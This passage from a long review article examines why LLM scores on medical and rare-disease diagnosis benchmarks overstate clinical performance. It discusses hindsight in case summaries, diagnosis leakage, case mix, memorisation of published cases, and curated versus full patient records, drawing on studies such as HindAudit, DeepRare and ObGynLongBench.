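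The models are a larger limitation. They had between 7 and 72 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server, which kept patient text private but ruled out the strongest commercial systems. A stronger model might need the clues less because it can infer more from the first few facts, or it might pick up subtler clues. The gap between the summary and the presentation-time record was 8.4 points for the smallest Qwen agent and 5.9 for the largest, which is weak evidence that the gap narrows as models become more capable.

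The diseases were also common, and Zhu and colleagues warn that rare ones may behave differently. Patients with rare diseases often go through years of tests and treatments before a diagnosis, so their records have more places where a clue could appear. But even if hindsight added the full 20 points on rare-disease records, it would explain less than half of RareSeek-R1's 49-point advantage from full text.

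### Why deleting the name is not enough

The usual precaution against hindsight is to remove the diagnosis from the case text. In *VeriDx* (2026), for example, an LLM checks whether the patient's presentation directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and the pipeline deletes the phrase if it does.

In HindAudit, such a filter rejected 34.6% of the benchmark-style summaries for stating the diagnosis, which the instructions had forbidden. Of the summaries that passed, 46.9% still contained a word from the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted those words from all four descriptions, scores fell by about 3 to 5 points for each, but the summary's lead over the presentation-time record rose from 14.2 to 14.8 points.

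Diagnosis names in the input do affect LLMs' scores. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested systems on records from the time of admission, and every system did worse on diagnoses that a reader has to infer than on those whose name, or every main word of it, occurs in the input. One small model, fine-tuned for the task, found 74% of the named diagnoses and 56% of the others. A clinician showed no such difference on the same task. This is compatible with the audit's result, because early records contain diagnosis words too, often for conditions the patient already had. Deleting those words lowers the scores from early and late records by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays.

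To find the source of the remaining signal, Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that weighs the words in each summary. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, was among the most useful words for identifying bleeding in the gut. "Clots" and the abbreviation "pe" were among the most useful for pulmonary embolism, as was "ercp", a procedure for examining and unblocking the bile ducts, for bile duct diseases. "Flatus" pointed to intestinal obstruction. Doctors ask whether a patient is still passing gas when they suspect a blocked bowel, so the word may reveal the doctor's suspicion whatever the patient answered.

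A filter would need to cover all of these, and even that might not help. The researchers deleted five classes of words from the summaries, covering diagnoses, investigations, treatments, the hospital stay and past history. The retrained classifier was then right 49.9% of the time, compared with 49.1% on the untouched summaries and 35.8% on the chief complaint alone. Ordinary descriptions of symptoms were enough to maintain the score. The choice and precision of those descriptions may reflect knowledge of the diagnosis, which deleting a list of words cannot remove.

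Some benchmarks replace the diagnosis with a placeholder and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, which can make the problem worse. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the classifier's accuracy rose to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of placeholders differ between diseases. The two LLMs whose results they report performed almost the same whether the diagnosis was replaced with a placeholder or simply deleted.

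Treatments are the clue most relevant to rare diseases. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Jian Yang, Peilin Liu and colleagues, *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage in large language model systems* (2026), as the work closest to their own. By their account, it showed that LLMs infer a rare disease from the treatments mentioned in narratives written after the diagnosis was known. In a separate paper, Tao Yang and colleagues, who built RareSeek-R1, present this kind of clue very differently.

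Tao Yang and colleagues count treatments such as sildenafil among the valuable evidence that HPO terms leave out. But when doctors prescribe sildenafil for high pressure in the lung arteries, they have usually already recognised the condition. If they prescribed it during the admission in which they made the diagnosis, a model that reads "sildenafil" and answers "pulmonary arterial hypertension" has mostly repeated their conclusion. If the patient arrived already taking the drug, the clue is fair in that any doctor could have seen it, but someone had probably already made the diagnosis.

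Not every treatment reveals the diagnosis like this. The girl's doctors might have tried carbamazepine simply because phenobarbital had failed, in which case her response would be real evidence for KCNQ2 disease. But they might also have chosen it because one of them suspected KCNQ2, and the sentence in the record would be the same either way.

RaDaR's results from visits before anyone suspected the disease fit this concern. New treatments in those notes did not significantly help the model reach the correct diagnosis, as one would expect if treatments are informative mainly once a doctor has begun treating the right disease.

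### Could RareSeek-R1's records give the answer away?

When Tao Yang and colleagues tested how much each section of the record contributed, some of RareSeek-R1's scores were high enough to raise the possibility of leakage, where the record itself discloses the diagnosis. The following argument is inferred from the published figures and selection rules and is not one of their findings.

The 47.5% from the chief complaint alone is high for a model that must name a specific rare disease without a list to choose from. In HindAudit, four LLMs reached 25.2% from the sex and chief complaint, even with a list of 50 common diagnosis groups. A classifier trained on other records from the same hospital reached about 37%, so familiarity with a hospital's patients can help considerably, and RareSeek-R1 had that advantage too.

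Some complaints may also have contained the diagnosis. The records come from the largest women's and children's hospital in South China, which presumably admits many children already diagnosed elsewhere. For such a child, the complaint might read "neuroblastoma found two months ago, admitted for chemotherapy". The researchers kept only each patient's first admission, which excludes later rounds of treatment but not children diagnosed at another hospital or an outpatient clinic. They report removing the diagnostic labels from 110 records for a comparison with physicians, but mention no such step in their description of the main test set.

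Test results were the other large contributor, adding 16 points when they came last. The selection rules make leakage plausible here as well. Each record had to state the rare disease in the discharge summary and contain at least one typical feature or equivalent objective evidence, such as a genetic result or a tissue report. A tissue report that names the tumour belongs in the record, but it leaves little to diagnose. The data description gives no cut-off date for the results, so the last step may include reports that arrived days after the doctors had to decide.

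The removal results are harder to interpret. Removing the complaint from the complete record lowered the score by 22 points, while removing every test result lowered it by 16. A complaint normally just summarizes the history of the present illness, which was still in the record. A diagnosis disclosed in the complaint doesn't explain the larger drop well, because it would normally appear in the history too. The model may instead handle incomplete records badly, especially those missing their usual opening.

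RareSeek-R1 scored 47.3% on the 110 records without labels, 21 points below its main result. The choice of diseases, rather than the missing labels, could explain most of the drop. Those records covered only 12 neurological and metabolic diseases, and metabolic diseases were among the model's weakest in the main test as well, at 49.8%. The most senior group of physicians scored 57.6% on the same records, which is partial evidence that the answers were not obvious without the labels.

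RareSeek-R1 also scored 71.9% on 283 records from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. This is evidence that it had not merely learned the habits of particular hospitals. The result does not show whether leakage raised the score, because the researchers selected those records by the same rules, and a model can read a disclosed diagnosis as easily in one hospital's notes as in another's. GPT-5 scored 57.8% without special training on such records.

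RaDaR's results limit how much of narratives' advantage can be explained by leakage. Its records stopped just before the first mention of the diagnosis, which removed the name and the later treatments and results, and full text still beat phenotype terms by about 33 points. Cutting records there is a much stricter precaution than deleting names, though it would leave in any clues that came before the first mention.

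Searching the 4,306 RareSeek-R1 records for the name of each patient's disease would show how often each section states the diagnosis. A clinician would need dated entries to identify which drugs and tests were ordered because a doctor already suspected the disease.

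## Published cases compared with patients in ordinary clinics

Hindsight affects how doctors describe a case, and doctors also select which cases to publish. The case of the girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy could well reach a journal and then a benchmark, since her illness is severe and a laboratory found the gene responsible. Her father's case probably never would. His seizures stopped within a month, nobody tested him, and his hospital file describes a newborn who had seizures and recovered. This difference in case mix can change a program's score even when the input form, the terms and the timing all match the clinic's.

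### How accuracy can fall when the program has not changed

A program's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the individual diseases, weighted by how common each disease is in the test:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_d p_d \, a_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of patients who have disease d, and $a_d$ is the share of those patients whom the program diagnoses correctly. Take three invented diseases. Disease A causes an unmistakable combination of features, B is less distinctive, and C looks much like several common illnesses. Journals often print cases of A and seldom print cases of C, while a clinic sees far more of C. Here are 100 patients from each setting:

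| Disease | Program's accuracy | Published patients | Correct | Clinic patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 10% | 20 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| All | | 100 | 57 | 100 | 29 |

Accuracy falls from 57% to 29%, although the program is as good at each disease as before. The different mix of diseases can also reverse the ranking of two programs. A second program that correctly diagnoses 40% of the patients with each disease would trail by 17 percentage points on the published cases and lead by 11 in the clinic.

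Real LLMs vary at least this much between conditions. When Kim and colleagues used their most detailed prompt to ask GPT-4 for faulty genes, it never suggested 88 of the 165 correct genes. Across all prompts, it put *FOXG1* among its first ten suggestions in 22% of answers, though *FOXG1* was never correct. Because the LLMs favoured much-studied genes, GPT-4's score on any collection depended heavily on how many of the patients had a fault in one. Google Scholar returned about 1,000 results for *DHX30*, which no model suggested, and 471,000 for *BRCA1*.

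The invented example simplifies by keeping the accuracy for each disease fixed. In the clinic, accuracy on each disease would probably also fall, because a patient with a mild or early form of disease A, or with two other illnesses as well, is harder to diagnose than the patient a journal would choose to describe.

### Who gets into a collection

All 5,213 patients in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues had a diagnosis, because a test needs a known answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out patients whose investigations found nothing, the ones doctors would most want help with.

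Researchers disagree about which other kinds of case are more likely to be published. Zhao and colleagues, who built DeepRare, expect cases from research papers to be relatively easy because they are "often typical and well-documented". Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the *LiveClin* benchmark from recent case reports, write that such reports typically present unexpected findings. Both can be right because journals print different kinds of paper. An article that defines a new disease describes what a group of patients share, while a report on a single patient with a known disease usually needs an unexpected finding to be published. Phenopacket Store has about seven patients per publication, so most of its patients probably appeared in articles about groups.

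Wang and colleagues examined whether the surplus of rare diseases in case reports distorts model scores. Clinicians labelled each case as rare or common, and for most models, accuracy on the two groups differed by less than five points. GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models did better on the rare cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that rarity has little effect, which seems true within their collection. But journals have little reason to publish a case of a common disease unless something about the patient is unusual, so the common cases in this comparison are not like ordinary clinic patients.

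Collections taken directly from hospitals also leave out many patients whom a clinic still has to see. Zhao and colleagues found 14,098 patients with a rare-disease diagnosis among the records of 42,248 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. They dropped 8,278 of these (59%) because their software could not extract usable HPO terms from the records. To compare DeepRare with physicians, they drew 200 of the remaining patients, then removed 37 whose outpatient notes the physicians considered too thin to judge.

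Benchmarks of solved rare cases also leave out people without a rare disease. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues included 4,825 people who were healthy or had common diseases alongside 1,227 patients with rare diseases. DeepSeek-V3, DeepRare's default LLM, recognised 91% of the rare-disease patients. Judging from the reported precision, it also labelled about 63% of the others as having a rare disease. A small classifier that they trained on about 115,000 patient descriptions recognised 86% of the rare-disease patients and mislabelled about 4% of the others.

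The share of the classifier's "rare" labels that are correct also depends on how common rare diseases are among the people tested. In this test, a fifth of the people had a rare disease, and 84% of the "rare" labels were correct. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in a practice where 1 patient in 100 had a rare disease, only about 17% of those labels would be correct.

### Rare diseases in one hospital's notes

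One way to avoid relying on published cases is to search hospital notes for rare diseases. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston records that the hindsight audit also used. More than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct equivalent among the hospital's billing codes, so they used an LLM-based program to search each patient's notes for names of rare diseases. The program ran twice, once with a setting that gives consistent answers and once with a setting that gives more varied ones, and found mentions in 223 patients.

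Four medical students then read each mention in context and decided whether the patient really had a rare disease. The test includes only the diseases on which at least three students agreed, which left 145 patients and 120 different diseases. Agreement among the students was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

The same program extracted HPO terms from the patients' discharge summaries and produced an average of 128 terms per patient, compared with 10 in RAMEDIS, one of the public collections. Eiz AlDin and colleagues removed any term that was also the name of a rare disease. They then asked five LLMs with downloadable weights for the ten most likely rare diseases. These are the shares of the 145 patients for whom a correct disease appeared, in percent:

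| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.3 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.6 | 27.6 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 31.0 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 11.0 | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| Mixtral | 7.6 | 15.2 | 20.7 |

Some patients had more than one rare disease. Llama 3.3, the best model, listed 40.1% of the 192 diseases. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the general model.

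These patients are closer to a hospital's real population than published cases are, but the correct answer is any rare disease recorded in the notes, whether or not it brought the patient to hospital, so the task isn't quite diagnosis. For example, if a man came in with a broken hip, his notes might mention sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, from 20 years earlier. Most of his 128 terms would describe the hip, his diabetes and his confusion after the operation. A model that failed to suggest sarcoidosis would be marked wrong, even though no doctor was looking for it. Having several illnesses at once is normal for hospital patients and makes diagnosis harder, but this test can't separate that difficulty from the effect of asking for diseases that may be unrelated to the admission.

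Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that missing information did not cause most of the failures, because nearly every patient had at least one term that Orphanet lists for the disease. One match is weak evidence, since by their own count a single term can belong to as many as 1,026 diseases. A more informative result is that the patients whom the models diagnosed correctly shared far more terms with Orphanet's description of the disease than the patients whom the models missed. Typical patients were easier to diagnose, as one would expect if published cases make a program look more accurate because they are typical.

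Eiz AlDin and colleagues also note that their Top-10 scores are about 35% below those in an earlier study of an LLM system for rare diseases. Other comparisons make the drop look smaller. Llama 3.3 scored 35.2%, close to the 36.8% that o1-preview scored on Phenopacket Store, which has curated terms and published patients. The models and scoring rules differ, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that LLM performance drops sharply on hospital patients, as Exomiser's did in Yang and colleagues' test.

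### The same method on generated and real notes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis*, ran the same models on published cases and hospital patients. For the published cases, they gave GPT-4 the age, sex and HPO terms of patients from Phenopacket Store, with at most two patients per disease or gene, and had it write a clinical note for each. The resulting 5,980 notes are a weak substitute for real ones because GPT-4 had only these details to work from. For the hospital patients, they collected 220 real notes from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia on patients with genetically confirmed diagnoses.

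They tested Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama model that its makers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each model answered a plain prompt and several elaborate ones. In some, it first worked through five questions modelled on an expert's reasoning. In others, software searched the HPO and OMIM databases and added what it found to the prompt, either before or after that reasoning. These are some of the Top-10 scores, in percent:

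| Task and method | Generated notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, Llama 3.3, plain prompt | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Disease, Llama 3.3, search then reasoning | 37.9 | 27.7 |
| Disease, DeepSeek-trained Llama, plain prompt | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| Gene, DeepSeek-trained Llama, plain prompt | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Gene, DeepSeek-trained Llama, reasoning then search | 41.5 | 25.9 |

With the plain prompt, both models named the disease almost as often from real notes as from generated ones. The gap of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Llama's 30.5% is 67 of 220 patients, a sample too small to rule out a true fall of about 8 points.

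For genes, by contrast, the best result fell 16 points, from 42.1% on generated notes (with search before reasoning) to 25.9% on real notes. The fall is almost as large when the method stays the same, as the last row of the table shows. Wu and colleagues accepted a disease name if its meaning was close enough to the recorded diagnosis, while a gene symbol is either right or wrong, so some errors may lower the gene score but not the disease score. The hospital's patients may also have had more obscure genes. Another possibility is that the score on generated notes is inflated, because the search database contains HPO annotations, which may share sources with the published patients.

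Searching before reasoning raised Llama's disease score by 5 points on the generated notes but lowered it by nearly 3 on the real ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an early search retrieves irrelevant material when notes are long and untidy. A developer who tuned the system only on the generated notes would have chosen the version that did worse on the real ones.

### One system, nine groups of patients

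Besides the seven public collections behind DeepRare's average score, Zhao and colleagues tested it on patients from two Chinese hospitals. They expected research papers to supply the easiest cases, reports submitted by scientists and families to be harder, and clinics to be the hardest. These are the Top-1 scores from HPO terms alone, in percent, beside those of DeepSeek-V3 without DeepRare's tools:

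| Collection | Source of patients | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | research papers | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| LIRICAL | research papers | 33.2 | 56.0 |
| DDD | gene–disease database | 34.0 | 43.0 |
| RAMEDIS | submitted cases | 40.1 | 72.6 |
| MyGene2 | submitted cases | 20.8 | 72.6 |
| HMS | clinic in Hannover | 42.1 | 57.0 |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | hospital in Boston | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Xinhua Hospital | hospital in Shanghai | 42.4 | 58.3 |
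| Hunan Children's Hospital | hospital in Changsha | not given | 33.3 |

The groups did not follow the expected order of difficulty. For DeepSeek-V3 alone, the Shanghai patients were the easiest of all, even though they averaged only four HPO terms each, and the Hannover patients came next. The Boston patients were among the hardest. Case mix evidently varies between hospitals. The Shanghai records came from outpatient and emergency visits by people with genetic diseases, many of whom had probably come because of that disease. The Boston records are discharge summaries from a general hospital, where a rare disease may have been incidental, as in MIMIC-RD.

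How well DeepRare's 57.18% average predicts its score in a hospital depends on which patients are tested. It scored 58.3% in Shanghai, but 64.4% on the 163 patients from the same hospital whom Zhao and colleagues used for the comparison with physicians. On the hospital's 168 patients whose exomes (the protein-coding parts of DNA) had been sequenced, it scored 39.9% from HPO terms. Doctors presumably order this test more often when the symptoms do not settle the diagnosis. All the Hunan patients had also had it, which may be why DeepRare scored so low there. Adding the DNA data raised the scores for sequenced patients to 69.1% in Shanghai and 63.6% in Hunan.

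DeepRare's lowest score in Shanghai, 37.3%, was on the 153 patients whose diseases were missing from its case bank. This was 21 points below its score on the full Shanghai set. Case mix, rather than the missing cases, probably accounts for about 16 of those points, because DeepSeek-V3, which has no case bank, also scored lower on this group (26.1%, compared with 42.4% on the full set). A disease that never occurs in a bank of nearly 68,000 cases is likely to be obscure, and LLMs are less accurate on obscure diseases.

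### Textbook descriptions and patients' own accounts

An early study tested LLMs on textbook-style descriptions of typical patients. In *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions*, Flaharty, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked ten LLMs, including ChatGPT-4 and Llama-2-chat, about 63 genetic conditions. Each question gave two to five characteristic features of the condition, according to Reese and colleagues. The models' initial accuracy ranged from 21% to 90%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Large Language Models Are Less Accurate Analyzing Patient-Written Summaries*.

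Flaharty and colleagues then asked patients at the NIH Clinical Center, a US research hospital, to describe their own conditions. The accounts ranged from one sentence to a few paragraphs and varied much more in style and content than the textbook questions, according to NHGRI, the US genome institute where Flaharty worked. Epocrates' *Patient narratives challenge AI’s diagnostic capabilities* (2024) reported that some models identified only 1% of these patients' conditions and the best identified 21%, which was no better than the worst model had done on the textbook questions.

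Accuracy rose again when the researchers replaced the patients' descriptions with standardised questions about the same conditions, so an unusual set of diseases can't explain the whole fall. Patients don't know which of their features a geneticist would consider characteristic, and may leave out the most useful one or never have noticed it. These patients knew their diagnoses, so any hindsight in their accounts should have helped the models.

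The study tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Current ones would surely do better on both kinds of description, so the study is useful mainly for the size of the contrast between the two kinds. Reese and colleagues found a similar contrast between textbook cases and published patients, whose descriptions are much less tidy than a textbook's, though tidier than those in a clinic. The best models had put the correct condition in the top ten for 81–89% of the 63 textbook-like cases, while o1-preview did so for 36.8% of the 5,213 published patients.

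### Cases that a model may have read

Publication itself can also raise scores, because an LLM whose training text included a case report may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. This memorisation, or data contamination, would not raise scores on private hospital records. Testing the model on cases published after its training data ended would check for this effect.

Kim and colleagues checked for contamination with their 130 newly published patients. Accuracy was 44.4%, higher than on the older cases. Results on the older cases differed little between runs in August 2023 and June 2024, and the team concluded that contamination was not a significant concern.

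Searching for gene names to find the new cases probably favoured much-cited genes, which weakens that conclusion. Suppose memorisation had raised a model's score on the old cases from 20% to 30%. If the new cases involved famous genes that the model could get right 44% of the time without any memory of the patients, its score would still rise, hiding the effect of memorisation. GPT-4's scores varied widely across the five sources of the original set, which shows that the choice of patients can easily have an effect this large.

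Kim and colleagues also compared the old and new cases for genes that occur in both sets. This removes the difference in how well known the genes are, but other differences remain. The new descriptions were longer, averaging 270 tokens compared with 160 to 190 for most of the old ones, and the new patients may have been more typical.

In LiveClin, Wang and colleagues kept the selection more constant. Their benchmark turns each case report into a series of multiple-choice questions, from first assessment to follow-up, and a model must answer all of them correctly to get credit for the case. The main set contains 1,407 reports from the first half of 2025, and the best of 26 models got 35.7% of the cases right. Many questions concern scans or treatment, so this score does not measure diagnosis alone.

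A pilot study used random samples of 200 cases from each half-year between early 2023 and early 2025, all processed the same way. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from the period its training data covered, and nearly 10 points lower on cases published afterwards. A case counts as correct only if every answer is right, which makes the gap look larger than it would for single questions. If each case had 4.7 questions, as in the main set, and errors were independent, the gap would correspond to a fall from about 84% to 80% per question. Chance could explain part of the gap because each sample was small, but the other models showed the same pattern, and GPT-5 scored between 34.1% and 36.8% on three later sets of new cases.

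A consistent fall in performance after the training cut-off is stronger evidence for memorisation than Kim and colleagues' result is against it. But Wang and colleagues say that models may have memorised old cases and may also lack new medical knowledge, and their design can't separate these two causes. A lack of new knowledge would lower performance on recent cases even if a model had memorised none of the old ones. This could matter a great deal in rare diseases, because a model can't name a disease first described after its training ended. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of 260 to 280 newly discovered genetic diseases a year.

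Comparing a model's scores on older and newer cases is a reliable test for memorisation only if the cases are otherwise similar. Easier new cases can offset the drop in scores that would reveal memorisation, as may have happened in the study by Kim and colleagues, and harder ones can lower scores even when the model has memorised nothing.

Private hospital notes offer another check for memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to have read them. In Wu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 with the plain prompt scored only about 2 points lower on the private notes than on notes generated from published patients. Unless the hospital's patients were easier to diagnose, memorised diagnoses can't have added much to the higher score. Memorisation could explain more of the 16-point fall for genes. However, the generated notes, like term lists, don't contain the articles' own wording, so published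 patients are harder to recognise from them.

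## The same gap in other kinds of medical evaluation

Rare diseases have so few patients that a study can seldom change one feature of a test while holding the rest fixed. This is easier with common conditions, where tidy test cases are widespread too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios instead of real patient data.

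### Who picks out the relevant facts

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), an influential early comparison, used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. The records came from MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset that the hindsight audit also used. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The data rules barred sending the records to outside companies, so the researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 and four models derived from it. Llama 2 and the two medical models in the group had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical licensing exams.

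That exam success did not carry over to hospital records. On 80 of the patients, with all the necessary information supplied, three German doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors. Comparing exam and hospital results doesn't isolate any of the five parts of the gap, because exam questions and hospital records differ in form, selection of facts, patients and marking.

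A second comparison in the same study is much better controlled. In one version of the test, the researchers supplied the history, the physical examination, the abdominal scans and those laboratory results that diagnostic guidelines treat as relevant. In the other, the model received only the history and had to request everything else. The patients were the same. These are the shares of correct diagnoses, in percent:

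| Model | Information supplied | Model requests information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 | −13.3 |
| Open Assistant | 67.8 | 54.9 | −12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 | −11.2 |

This mainly measures the effect of curation, since the difference is whether a person or the model selects the facts. Some of the drop comes from errors in the models' requests, which had to follow a fixed format. The models made a formatting mistake once every two to four patients and asked for a nonexistent tool once every two to five.

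Hager and colleagues also tested whether the order of information mattered when models were given it instead of having to request it. They put the physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports in every possible order, always after the history. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points depending on the order, although the facts were identical. This was the largest variation among the models and diseases. The best order differed from disease to disease.

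Supplying less information often improved accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when the model received only the history and laboratory results, and its accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points with only the history and scan reports. As with Exomiser's key phenotypes, though, a clinic could not select information this way, because choosing the most useful test for pancreatitis requires already suspecting pancreatitis.

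To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers excluded patients whose history named the disease, kept only the "findings" section of each scan report, and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores. Some hindsight probably remains because the history came from the discharge summary, and the hindsight audit found that placeholders can be a clue. Both versions of the test share these flaws, so the flaws should affect each version's score more than the difference between the two scores.

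The study is out of date as a description of what LLMs can do. Its models couldn't reliably tell whether a laboratory value was above the normal range even when the prompt gave the range, labelling between 24% and 77% of high values correctly. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in April 2026, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The researchers worked at Harvard Medical School and at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, and their material included real patients' cases, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes. This result reverses the earlier study's ranking of doctors and models. It doesn't show whether the newer model would also lose accuracy when it has to find the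 relevant facts for itself, because the model was compared with doctors and not with its own performance on a tidier version of the same cases.

### Evidence buried in a long record

Newer models do still lose accuracy in that situation. In *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the cases are 1,500 decisions in the care of 976 pregnant women at one Chinese hospital. For each decision, the researchers took a rule from a textbook or guideline, found a point in a patient's record where it applied, and wrote a multiple-choice question. Every model answered each question three times:

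- with only the pieces of evidence that support the correct answer,
- with all the records from the day of the decision,
- with the patient's entire record up to that day.

The entire record averaged about 30,800 tokens, including 479 laboratory results and 25 notes. The researchers removed everything dated after the decision, so hindsight can't explain the differences. Patients and marking were also the same across the three inputs, which makes this the cleanest paired-input test of curation in this group. These are some of the scores, in percent, with an average calculated from all 17 LLMs:

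| Model | Evidence only | Same-day records | Entire record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.2 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 74.9 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| Average of 17 models | 73.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |

All 17 models scored 7.6 to 22.7 points lower with the entire record than with the selected evidence. Scores with the same-day records were similar to those with the entire record, but for a different reason. Same-day records are short but often lack information established at an earlier visit. The entire record contains everything needed, but the models failed to find or use it. Accuracy fell steadily as the records grew longer.

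The evidence-only scores are also an idealised upper limit, because someone who knew the right answer picked the evidence. A fairer comparison with the full record would use a summary by a doctor who did not know which rule the question was testing, but Xiang and colleagues did not include one.

The questions also fall into three groups by how much evidence the rule requires. With the entire record, the 17 models averaged 61.0% on questions that depend on one finding, 58.9% on those that combine several findings from around the same time, and 54.2% on those that need findings from different stages of the pregnancy. This fits the idea that the difficulty is in searching the record. But the main results give scores by question type only for the entire record, so the last group may simply involve harder medicine. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model overall, scored highest on the middle group.

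Three models, all of them medical, did worse with the entire record than with the same-day records. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to short context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. Short windows don't fully explain the result, because two general models with equally short windows did better with the longer record.

The researchers tested the cheap, fast versions of commercial LLMs and models small enough for a hospital to run itself, and they turned off extended reasoning in the models they ran themselves. Stronger LLMs might lose fewer points, but even Gemini-3-Flash, which lost less than every model except one weak one, dropped by more than 10. An agent that worked out what was being decided and then searched the record for relevant evidence did better than the other ways of reading the record.

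### Standard wording and everyday wording

Form is harder to isolate, because rewording a case usually changes its content too. Hashtarkhani, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Diagnosis Categorization in Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked five models to sort diagnoses from a radiotherapy department in Tennessee into 14 categories such as breast, lung and benign. Some diagnoses were the standard descriptions that go with billing codes, for example "Malignant neoplasm of glottis". The rest were free text from treatment forms, which included full sentences as well as abbreviations such as "left RMT", probably a site behind the last lower tooth. These are the shares that matched the judgement of two cancer specialists:

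| Model | Code descriptions (%) | Free text (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 81.9 | −8.9 |
| BioBERT | 90.8 | 81.6 | −9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9 | 75.9 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.0 | 64.2 | −16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 77.6 | 64.2 | −13.4 |

BioBERT is a small, older language model pretrained on biomedical text, which the researchers trained further for this task. It matched GPT-4o on both inputs and did much better than Gemini and Llama, so model size was not the most important factor.

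The two kinds of text describe different patients, so the case mix changes along with the form of the text. Hashtarkhani and colleagues used free text for the 720 patients, out of 3,456, who had no billing code. Those patients may lack a code partly because their diagnosis was unclear or didn't fit any code, and the models often failed on entries that the specialists had classed as "Unknown".

The scoring also affects the results. A specialist could file "metastatic esophageal adenocarcinoma" under metastasis or gastrointestinal cancer, and the prompt only told the model to choose the closest match. GPT-4o put 14 entries under lung or thoracic that the specialists had put under metastasis, about a sixth of its errors on free text. Some of these may be reasonable answers. Similarly, a third of its errors on the code descriptions were benign tumours that it classed by their location in the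 nervous system, while the researchers wanted all benign tumours in one group. So the fall of 9 to 17 points is a fair estimate of how much worse these models sort one hospital's uncoded entries, but only a loose upper limit on the effect of wording.

Generating the text makes it possible to vary the wording while keeping the patient the same. Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, sampled sets of symptoms from an existing collection and had an LLM write each set as a patient's own account at three levels of noise, producing 3,600 triplets. In one example, the plain version mentions dents in the nails and skin that reacts to temperature and humidity. The medium version keeps these details but adds slang, a memory of childhood sunburn and a point where the patient loses their train of thought.

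All three versions start from the same symptoms, so the design isolates the effect of form better than the cancer study does. But it covers only one kind of untidiness. In the example, the rambling patient still mentions every symptom, whereas real patients may leave out the most useful one, as the patients in Flaharty and colleagues' study probably did. The researchers tested small models from the BERT and T5 families after fine-tuning them on the benchmark. Such models learn patterns in their training text, including any regularities in the noise an LLM generates, so their results are a poor guide to how a general LLM handles a real patient's message.

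The best figures on this gap come from a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), which Raman and colleagues use to illustrate their method of splitting a gap into parts. LLMs identified the condition 95% of the time when doctors wrote a complete description of the case, and 83% of the time when lay users wrote the description and sent it as a single message. Accuracy fell to 64% when the information came out over a conversation, and to 34% when people used the LLM as an assistant and made the decision themselves, which was no better than people did without an LLM.

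The first fall, of 12 points, combines form with curation, because lay users choose which facts to mention as well as how to phrase them. The five-part sum doesn't include the next two falls, of 19 and 30 points, because it covers neither conversations nor what people do with the advice. In another conversational test, CRAFT-MD, four LLMs that did well on standardised exams also did worse in realistic conversations, according to Harvard Medical School. For an LLM that answers patients' own questions, the steps behind these falls probably matter more than spelling and slang.

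### Standard scenarios and laboratory reports

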